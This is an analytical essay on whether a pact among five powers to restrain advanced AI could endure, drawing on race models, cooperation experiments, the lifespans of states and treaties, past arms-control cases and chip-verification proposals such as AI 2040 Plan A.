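Besides being few, the five powers may have another advantage over the ten polluters. If a single breakout would ruin the pact for everyone, no member can leave and count on the others to carry on without it. But if the technology is extremely profitable, the penalty for building it has to be very large, and governments are most reluctant to carry out very large penalties.

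### A race in which information adds to the danger

If the pact fails, the powers may end up in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, assuming the first to finish gains a great deal. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

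A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

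s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a larger μ makes it safer, because skipping precautions then matters less compared with skill.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must lower its own to s − Δ to catch up. Its payoff from winning that way is s − Δ, and its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut safety if the first is no greater than the second, which holds as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety level within that limit. If the two teams are nearly equal in capability, the winner takes almost no precautions.

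The paper also solves the case in which each team knows only its own capability. For μ = 4, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 33% | 4% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 45% | 27% | 23% |

In this model, the race is never more dangerous when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. The race can be more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but it can be safer if μ and e are both low.

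This is hard to reconcile with the case for fast verification. Inspectors checking whether a government is cheating may also learn how close it is to success, and if the pact then collapses, that knowledge could make the race worse. Ideally, an inspection would confirm that nobody is building while revealing little about how well each side could build. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. The teams in their model cannot negotiate or punish each other, so it describes what happens without a pact and is poor evidence about how much information a working pact should share.

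### What happens when people play these games

Laboratory experiments have tested several versions of the problem with real money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group's total reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and they knew the chance in advance.

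If the group reached its target, a player who had paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 for certain. At a 90% risk, a player in a group where nobody paid could expect to keep only €4. Reaching the target was therefore better for everyone, but only five of the ten groups managed it, though the others came close. At a 50% risk one group in ten succeeded. None did at 10%, which is easy to defend because paying nothing left an expected €36. The failures at 90% are more worrying, since those groups had a shared interest, a clear target and full knowledge of the risk.

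Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then tested what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put 400 students in groups of ten, and each group could avoid a simulated catastrophe by contributing enough tokens. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 tokens, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

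Suppose a token costs €1 and a catastrophe costs each player €15. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has contributed 149, the player who adds the last token avoids losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra token in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for the token and €1.50 to the group, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma again.

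The students behaved accordingly, with groups that knew the threshold usually managing to stay on the safe side of it, while cooperation collapsed in groups that did not know it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across the experimental literature, where an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe all but guaranteed, although people still cooperate more than when there is no threshold. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when the uncertainty was below a certain level and fail above it, and their results strongly supported this.

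This suggests that it may not be enough for the five powers to agree that the technology is dangerous. If they don't know roughly how far anyone can go before the danger becomes acute, each can convince itself that one more step is probably safe. Research that better estimated that point could therefore help the pact, even if it didn't make the danger look greater.

A thirty-year pact also requires people to make sacrifices for others who can never repay them. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studied this with groups of five, each representing a generation. Each person could take up to 20 units from a shared pool, so a generation could take up to 100. If it took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

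When players chose individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled. Two were left in the third generation and none in the fourth. When each group voted instead and every member received the median of the votes, all 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

The formula for breakouts explains much of the difference. If each player has a 32% chance of being greedy, the chance that at least one of five is greedy is about 85%. Under median voting, it takes three greedy players to empty the pool, which would happen about 19% of the time. Players also became less greedy under voting, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would exploit them. The share who chose 10 units or fewer rose to 88%, which lowers the chance of three greedy players in a group to about 1.4%.

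Voting worked only when it bound everyone. In another version, three players voted and the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate longer games, in which 84% of the pools survived 15 generations under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. The five powers look much more like the partial version, because no vote can bind a state that refuses to accept it.

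Punishment by other players is a possible substitute. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let players in a similar game punish members of their own generation, which was partially successful in sustaining cooperation. All of these experiments involve small sums and players with no armies, voters or secrets, so they are better evidence about which rules help than about how often governments would succeed.

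### A Swiss village and five armed states

Some communities have cooperated for far longer than any experiment could run. Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, has managed its irrigation channels successfully since at least 1483, according to Global Geneva's *Törbel*. Agrarian Trust's *Ostrom’s Eight Design Principles for a Successfully Managed Commons* adds that the villagers have kept careful records of who holds which land and adapted their rules as circumstances changed. One of these rules allowed each household to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter, which neighbours could check by counting the cows.

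Elinor Ostrom compared Törbel with other long-lived commons, and with some that had failed. Ostrom (1990), in *Design Principles Illustrated by Long-Enduring Common Property Resource Limitations*, a table in her book *Governing the Commons*, sets out eight features of the lasting ones. Some of them suit a pact between five armed states much better than others:

| Design principle | Does it carry over? |
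|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly. The members are easy to name, but other states and companies may learn to build the technology |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to costs | Yes, if the members can agree on shares |
| Users can help change the rules | Yes. Each state has to consent anyway |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly. Rivals have military secrets to protect |
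| Penalties that start small and grow | Poorly |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Only while the losing side accepts the result |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | There is no authority above the members |
| Several layers of organisation, from local to regional | Within each state, but not above it |

Small first penalties work in a village because one extra cow does little damage, and a warning gives its owner a chance to stop. They are much riskier where the first serious violation could give a state a lasting lead. The five powers could still use them for late reports or blocked inspections, as long as they had a far stronger response ready for a breakout.

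The missing authority is harder to replace. Barrett sees the lack of third-party enforcement as the real difference between international and local commons. A villager who ignores a ruling may eventually lose his property in court, while a state with nuclear weapons can ignore a ruling and dare the others to respond. Each of the five governments can force its own companies to obey, but only the other four can hold it to the pact.

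## How long states, institutions and treaties have lasted

The five powers' pact needs a hazard rate of about 0.35% a year to have a 90% chance of lasting thirty years. Researchers have measured how long empires, states, constitutions and international organisations survived, so we can check how often people have built anything that durable. A convenient span for comparing them is 24 years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050.

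### Empires and states

In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) examined a few dozen ancient empires and found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. If the hazard is constant, meaning that an empire's risk of ending doesn't change with age, the standard deviation of the lifespans should equal their mean, and the median should be about 69% of the mean. The mean was 298 years, the standard deviation 310 and the median 210, or 70% of the mean. Ciliberti also tested the full set of lifespans and found no statistically significant departure from a constant hazard, but notes that this doesn't prove the hazard is constant.

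An average life of 298 years means a chance of ending of about 0.34% a year, so the pact would have to be about as durable as an average empire. The limit for each of its five members, about 0.07% a year, corresponds to an average life of about 1,400 years. Only two of Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted that long.

A larger study of states, by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues, reached a different result. Across 324 pre-modern states, the risk of ending rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The researchers found the same pattern in a second database of 291 societies, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years and keeps climbing.

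Neither account gives yearly rates, but an invented example shows how much age could matter. Suppose a state's yearly risk of ending rises steadily from zero at its founding to 0.9% at age 200 and then stays there, which gives an average life of about 200 years. A state founded today would have a 99% chance of surviving 24 years, compared with 81% for a state more than 200 years old. If the risk were constant and the average life the same, both would have an 89% chance.

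The two results conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. Luke Kemp, who worked with Scheffer, built the main dataset of states, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024). It lists 30 candidates that he left out because their dates were too uncertain or they might not qualify as states. These include Elam and the Venetian Empire, which are among the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data. Leaving out a few very long-lived states makes long survival look rarer. Ciliberti also counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but treats every Chinese dynasty as separate.

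What counts as an ending matters even more for the pact. Kemp's dates can mark the breakdown of a whole society, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. A treaty may survive events like these. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its treaty obligations, and in 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to join the START arms-reduction treaty that the Soviet government had signed. If five states each had the hazard of Ciliberti's average empire, and their fates were independent, the chance of all five surviving 24 years would be 67%. The pact's chance could be higher if successor governments honoured it, or much lower if governments withdrew while their states were stable.

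### Constitutions

A constitution resembles a pact more than an empire does, because people write it down at a known date and can replace it without destroying the country. Only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, according to a summary of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. The publisher's description is almost identical but gives nine years, so one of the two presumably contains a misprint.

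If a constitution's risk of ending is the same every year, a median lifespan of nineteen years gives it a 42% chance of lasting 24 years (0.5 raised to the power 24/19), and a median of nine years gives it a 16% chance. An earlier account from the University of Illinois, where Elkins and Ginsburg were collecting data on some 760 constitutions, put the average lifespan at 16 years. That would give a 22% chance.

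Ginsburg also said there was "a lot of infant mortality" among constitutions. That is a reason to doubt that the hazard is constant, because a constitution that has survived its first few years should have better prospects than a new one. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political systems last in African countries, found a U-shaped risk in some of them. The risk was high at the start, then roughly constant, and rose again as governments lost legitimacy.

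Survival depends on crises as well as age. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found that wars and other shocks destabilise constitutions, and their theory treats ambitious executives as a principal threat. The pact would face both dangers. A president who wants fewer constraints may object to an international promise as much as to a constitutional limit, and would probably find the promise easier to abandon.

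### International organisations

The closest comparison is with organisations that governments create by agreement. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 of these, founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist.

The organisations that had ended lasted 23 years on average. This figure leaves out the 343 that still existed, some of them more than a century old. Using it as the average life of all organisations would wrongly suggest that only about 35% last 24 years.

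The death counts give a better estimate. All 561 organisations in the dataset had at least ten years in which to fail, and 47 died in their first decade, so about 92% survived it. About 64 more died in their second decade, so at most 80% survived twenty years. If organisations kept dying at the second decade's rate, about 76% would reach 24 years. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because organisations founded after 1995 had not finished their second decade by 2015, and some will have died before finishing it.

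These numbers don't fit a constant yearly risk well. The risk was about 0.9% a year in the first decade and at least 1.3% in the second. Yet eleven of the 24 organisations founded before 1900 were still working in 2015, which implies an average risk of no more than about 0.7% a year over their lives. The group is small, but the risk seems to rise after the founding years and later fall.

The risk also varied greatly between periods, partly because a world war can end many agreements at once. One organisation ceased to exist in the first decade of the twentieth century, while eight, or 19% of those in existence, did so between 1910 and 1919.

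Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with global membership and broad purposes were more likely to survive. Security organisations had higher than average mortality, and states tended not to replace them. The five powers' pact would be a security agreement with few members and a narrow purpose, so 76% may be too optimistic for it. In Barrett's theory, cooperation is easier to sustain with few members. But if a small organisation's original purpose disappears, its members have fewer other uses for it.

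International organizations are more likely to end when a larger share of their members withdraws, according to the conference paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* In a group of five, a single departure removes 20% of the members. The paper also associates withdrawal by a region's leading power with the organization's survival, and reports that many of these powers later return, often after reforms. That is less encouraging for a pact that one member could ruin while outside it.

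Successors replaced 61 of the 218 organisations that count as dead, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body, as when two European space organisations became the European Space Agency. So cooperation may have continued under another name in nearly half the cases.

Other organisations survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations from 1950 onwards by activity. About 52% were functioning, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. Another 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were "zombies", which kept some operations going but achieved little of what their founders wanted. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, was founded in 1988 and held no full meeting in the eighteen years before 2012.

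Gray's proportions suggest that about 58% of surviving economic organisations are functioning. If the same share applied to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's organisations, the chance of one still functioning after 24 years would be about 44%, rather than 76%. The samples differ, so this is only a rough indication of how much zombie organisations matter.

| What was measured | Data and method | Result | Chance of lasting 24 years |
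|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient empires | About 40 empires, 3000 BCE to 600 CE; curve fitted to lifespans | Constant risk, average life about 220 years | 90% |
| Empires of all periods | 168 empires; curve fitted to lifespans | Constant risk fits, average life 298 years | 92% |
| Pre-modern states | 324 states, checked against 291 societies; survival analysis | Risk rises for two centuries, then levels off | Depends on age; 81% to 99% in the invented example |
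| National constitutions | About 760 since 1789; start and end dates | Half last more than nineteen years | 42%, or 16% if the median is nine |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 561 founded 1815–2005; survival analysis | 218 dead by 2015 | About 76% |
| Economic organisations | Coded by activity since 1950 | 52% functioning, 38% zombies, 10% dead | About 44% still functioning, combining this row with the one above |

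A constant hazard is a reasonable approximation for empires, but it hides the effects of age and war in most of the other rows. It doesn't work for a treaty with a fixed end date, which has no risk of expiring before that date and will almost certainly expire then unless its members act.

### Lasting is not the same as working

A treaty can remain in force for decades without changing what anyone does. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tested this in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* by collecting every study they could find that measured a treaty's impact. The ten-year project went through 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 such studies, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

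Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security produced no measurable benefit overall, and some may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, names the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which child labour increased, as the treaty with the most harmful effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

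Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the one feature of treaty design that showed promise. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Verification, one of the four tasks, therefore seems to achieve little if a state that fails inspection faces no consequences. The review also found suggestive evidence that treaties negotiated in smaller groups worked better, which would favour a pact among five.

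The studies may overstate the effect of enforcement, because governments accept penalties more readily in treaties they already intend to keep. They may also understate the effect of treaties if governments sign them on problems that are getting worse, since a treaty can then look useless even when it has slowed the damage. The studies compare countries and years that differed in many ways, and no statistical adjustment removes all of those differences.

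An average over a policy area also doesn't show what one well-designed treaty can do. The review's result for environmental treaties is compatible with the success of the Montreal Protocol, which had trade penalties that most environmental treaties lack. The review covered only treaties with more than two countries, so it provides no evidence about agreements between Washington and Moscow.

### Six attempts to hold a technology back

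Governments have tried to restrain several technologies that some of them wanted. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each attempt handled the four tasks.

| Case | Agreeing | Verifying | Enforcing | Renewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Strong: every state joined | Good, with one serious lapse | Strong: trade restrictions and payments | Strong: members tightened it repeatedly |
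| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Strong, but three states that built weapons never joined | Partial | Partial | Strong: made permanent in 1995 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Strong | Almost none | Weak | Weak: members failed to add inspections |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Good, but fragile in Washington | Strong | Strong against Iran, absent against the United States | Failed |
| New START (2010) | Strong | Strong for about nine years | Weak | One extension, then expiry |
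| Human cloning | Partial: many national bans, no global treaty | Weak | National law only | Little needed so far |

Without verification, a state can break a treaty on a large scale, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention provided no inspectors to check that they complied. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

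Other governments suspected that the Soviet programme existed, but the convention's remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, after a defector had described it to British intelligence. When cheating takes twenty years to detect, the payoffs used earlier for the five powers imply that the prospect of detection deters only governments that value next year at least about 97% as much as this one. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

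Unlike the convention, the Iran deal included verification. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and to enrich to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% usual for weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored its facilities and repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. If Iran broke the deal, any of the other parties could bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto.

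Verification of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked as intended, but a change of government in the United States undid the deal within three years. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, which he could do because President Obama had not negotiated it as a treaty approved by the Senate. The deal's penalties were designed to restrain Iran, and the remaining parties had no comparable way to restrain the United States. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and UN sanctions returned that September.

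New START failed more slowly. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two governments had already used it in 2021.

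In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. That would have been an informal promise without inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after exactly fifteen years. Trump called for a new agreement instead of an extension, and no treaty now limited the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Inspectors had been able to do their work for most of the fifteen years, so the main obstacle to keeping the treaty going was getting two governments that had become much more hostile to renew it.

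The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 members. It allows five of them to keep nuclear weapons, while the rest promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

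One strength of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, when its original 25-year term was ending. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while a member. In response, the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. But members may leave with three months' notice, and Security Council sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

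The Montreal Protocol comes closest to succeeding at all four tasks. It has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org. The treaty attracted members through the trade restrictions and payments that Barrett credits, and regular amendments added new chemicals as scientists learned more.

Verification failed for several years before scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Anyone with the right instruments can detect such chemicals far from the factory, without needing a government's permission.

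Unlike in the other cases, countries restrained human cloning without a global treaty. After researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce children. United Nations negotiations for a binding ban failed because governments disagreed about whether to also prohibit cloning for medical research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although scientists in Shanghai reported cloning monkeys in 2018.

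### What the survivors can hide

The most familiar examples of cooperation are the ones that lasted. If governments signed a hundred pacts, each with the same 3% chance of ending every year, about 22 would remain after fifty years. A historian who studied only those 22 might credit good design or wise leaders, even though the pacts had survived by luck.

Institutions that exist today also look more durable than institutions in general, because long-lived ones are around for longer and so are more likely to be picked at any given moment. Suppose new constitutions appear at a steady rate, last 16 years on average and face the same risk of ending every year. Those in force at any moment will then have an average total lifespan of 32 years. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni similarly complains that research on international organisations often examines a handful of famous survivors and ignores the failures.

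Databases can have the same problem. A comparison of nearly 700 large political entities in *Cliopatria*, a geographical record covering 3400 BCE to 2024, shows that most lasted a few centuries, whatever their size. But it includes only entities that lasted at least fifty years, so it may describe established states well but gives no estimate of how many new ones fail early.

Survivorship bias can also make restraint look harder than it is. A broken treaty leaves speeches, sanctions and sometimes a war, while a technology that nobody pursued may leave hardly any record. Secret violations have the opposite effect. In 1985, someone could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because they didn't know it was being violated. Some treaties that look successful today may also have been violated in secret.

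Even where a technology has clearly not spread, the agreement against it may not be the reason. Human cloning offers little profit or military advantage, and anyone who tried it would risk producing very sick children. It illustrates well Grace's point that societies can leave a technology alone without central authority, but it is much weaker evidence that they could leave alone a technology that promised great wealth and power.

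Giving up ozone-depleting chemicals became cheaper as chemical companies developed substitutes. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them when they had nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership still wanted biological weapons and broke the convention on a huge scale.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because many governments have seen great value in them. India, Pakistan and Israel, the three countries that stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted the bomb, all built one, while nearly all the members without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to. This comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because those three countries stayed out largely to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, and many members had no serious interest in them or relied on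 an ally's arsenal for protection.

South Korea and Taiwan are more informative, because both had strong enemies, capable scientists and secret weapons programmes in the 1970s. Both stopped under pressure from the United States, which they depended on for security. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 as it backed down, and Taiwan, which had signed in 1968, came under closer inspection. The restraint lasted even though the technology was attractive, but the United States did much of the enforcing, and none of the five powers would have a protector able to make the same threat.

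## How an international limit on AI could be kept for a decade

The five powers would have no protector to enforce their pact, so each would have to check for itself that the other four were complying, and be able to stop a cheat in time. Most designs for limiting advanced AI try to make this possible by controlling computer chips. Several aim to last a decade or two, which is much easier than lasting thirty years. A pact with about a 1% chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of lasting ten years.

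### Why chips are the point of control

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. They then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Anyone who has the weights or the training method can send them abroad in seconds. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and very few companies can make those chips.

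*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the main chokepoints in AI chip production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that turns them into AI processors. Only three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. One of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on a single German company for its mirrors, as three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, point out in Mint. A secret factory for leading AI chips is therefore infeasible today.

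Most chips go into data centres that use as much electricity as a power station can supply, which makes the data centres hard to hide. Control is weakest over chips that companies have already sold, which are considerably harder to track than new production, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Control would also weaken if many more factories could make the chips, or if developers could train a model across many small sites.

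### Three designs

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a recommendation, and its authors think governments will probably not follow it. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) would arrive in 2030, but the United States and China make a deal that delays it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

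- **Buy time.** Governments forbid an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve each other very quickly.
- **Publish the research.** Companies reveal how they train their leading models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries reach about the same level, so nobody has an overwhelming lead.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal fails, governments destroy the data centres built since it began.

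Under the timetable in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), AI research continues for most of this period. All new training stops in 2029 while inspectors locate the world's chips, and restarts under supervision in 2030. By 2035 AI matches top experts in every field, and governments hold it at that level while researchers work out how to make more capable systems trustworthy. The world's computing power keeps growing, from the equivalent of about 280 million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit) at the start of the deal to 60 billion in 2034.

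A stricter design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so companies could not train new models of that size, though they could keep using existing ones. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

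The Berkeley professors belong to a group whose October 2026 report proposes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make chips useful only for running approved ones. One way to do this is to build a particular model's weights into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but few companies want hardware tied to one model when a better one comes out every few months. A pause on new models would remove that drawback. As the new chips came into use, governments would retire the old ones. The professors expect that such a pause could last a decade or more.

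### What would make rivals sign

The country leading the AI race has the least reason to accept a tie. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of *Plan A*, gives the plan's reasons for expecting China to agree to one. China would share American fears about losing control of AI, and because it would be behind, an enforced tie would improve its position.

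An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that China probably wouldn't see things this way. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other areas. A confident rising power might not accept one of the most invasive deals in history to escape a defeat it doesn't expect. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal. That is true, but whichever side is ahead still has to give something up, and it would probably do so only if it feared the technology itself, as in the stag hunt.

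An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. They expect the two governments to get nearly every other country to join by offering security and access to AI, and by sanctioning those that refuse.

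The designs also differ in how much members would have to give up. The hardwired pause lets companies keep earning money from inference, and *Plan A* promises enormous economic growth. The MIRI draft allows continued use of existing AI but requires governments to give up better systems for an unknown period. That makes it the hardest of the three to justify to anyone who doesn't already accept its account of the danger.

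### Finding the chips

*Plan A* begins with companies declaring their chips, starting with those that have bought at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's total, or about 2,800 chips. About 1% of sales can't be traced. Satellite images locate half of these missing chips, and governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest. Alexander gives a slightly lower figure, with inspectors finding 98.5% of all chips.

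Inspectors then fit devices that can show whether a data centre is training models or only running them. The first set of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours, and would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to develop.

Scher and colleagues would also have intelligence agencies compare sales records with electricity use, follow up whistleblowers' reports and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Their proposed ban on research would be much harder to verify because a researcher can have an important idea without using any chips. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informers.

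Under the hardwired pause, inspectors would mainly check what a few factories produce. The professors concede that inspectors would also need a thorough census of existing chips. One computer training a small model might escape notice, but training a model far beyond today's leading ones would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to convince everyone else that those chips were being used for something else.

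Enforcement controls built into chips are still largely policy proposals that engineers cannot yet build, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). This matters most for *Plan A*, which relies partly on switches that would let one country shut down the other's chips.

### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time is how long a government would need to reach the prohibited capability after deciding to break the limit. The other members of a pact have to discover and stop a breakout within that time. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

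An invented example shows why this is harder with AI. Suppose that when the pact begins, training a dangerous model would take 100 million H100s running for a year, and that one government has secretly kept a million. Its breakout time is 100 years. Now suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed threefold every year. After t years, its breakout time is

B(t) = 100/3ᵗ years.

| Years since signing | H100s needed to train the model in a year | Breakout time with a million hidden H100s |
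|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 100 years |
| 2 | 11 million | 11 years |
| 4 | 1.2 million | 15 months |
| 6 | 137,000 | 50 days |
| 8 | 15,000 | 6 days |
| 10 | 1,700 | Less than a day |

The speeds in the last rows are too high, because adding more chips cannot shorten a training run indefinitely. But even this government, which seemed to be a century away from having its model, could have it within several years. If it begins training t years after signing, using the methods of that date, it finishes t + 100/3ᵗ years after signing. The earliest possible finish is about 5.2 years after signing.

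If inspectors found nine-tenths of the hidden chips, that date would move only from 5.2 years to 7.3, because the computing power needed falls threefold a year and two years of that would make up for almost the whole loss. If they found none, but the computing power needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, the date would move to 11.6 years. Slowing research would therefore cause a longer delay here than finding most of the hidden chips.

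Better chips also shorten breakout time. If the government could replace its million hidden chips every year with chips 50% faster, its breakout time would fall from 15 months to three after four years. This is why all three designs control new chips as well as old ones.

Each design also has to deal with better algorithms. *Plan A* steers progress towards bigger data centres and away from new methods, because a hidden project can copy a method but not a data centre. Alexander reports that, by *Plan A*'s calculations, a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The MIRI draft bans research into better algorithms. The Berkeley professors say that how long their pause can last depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

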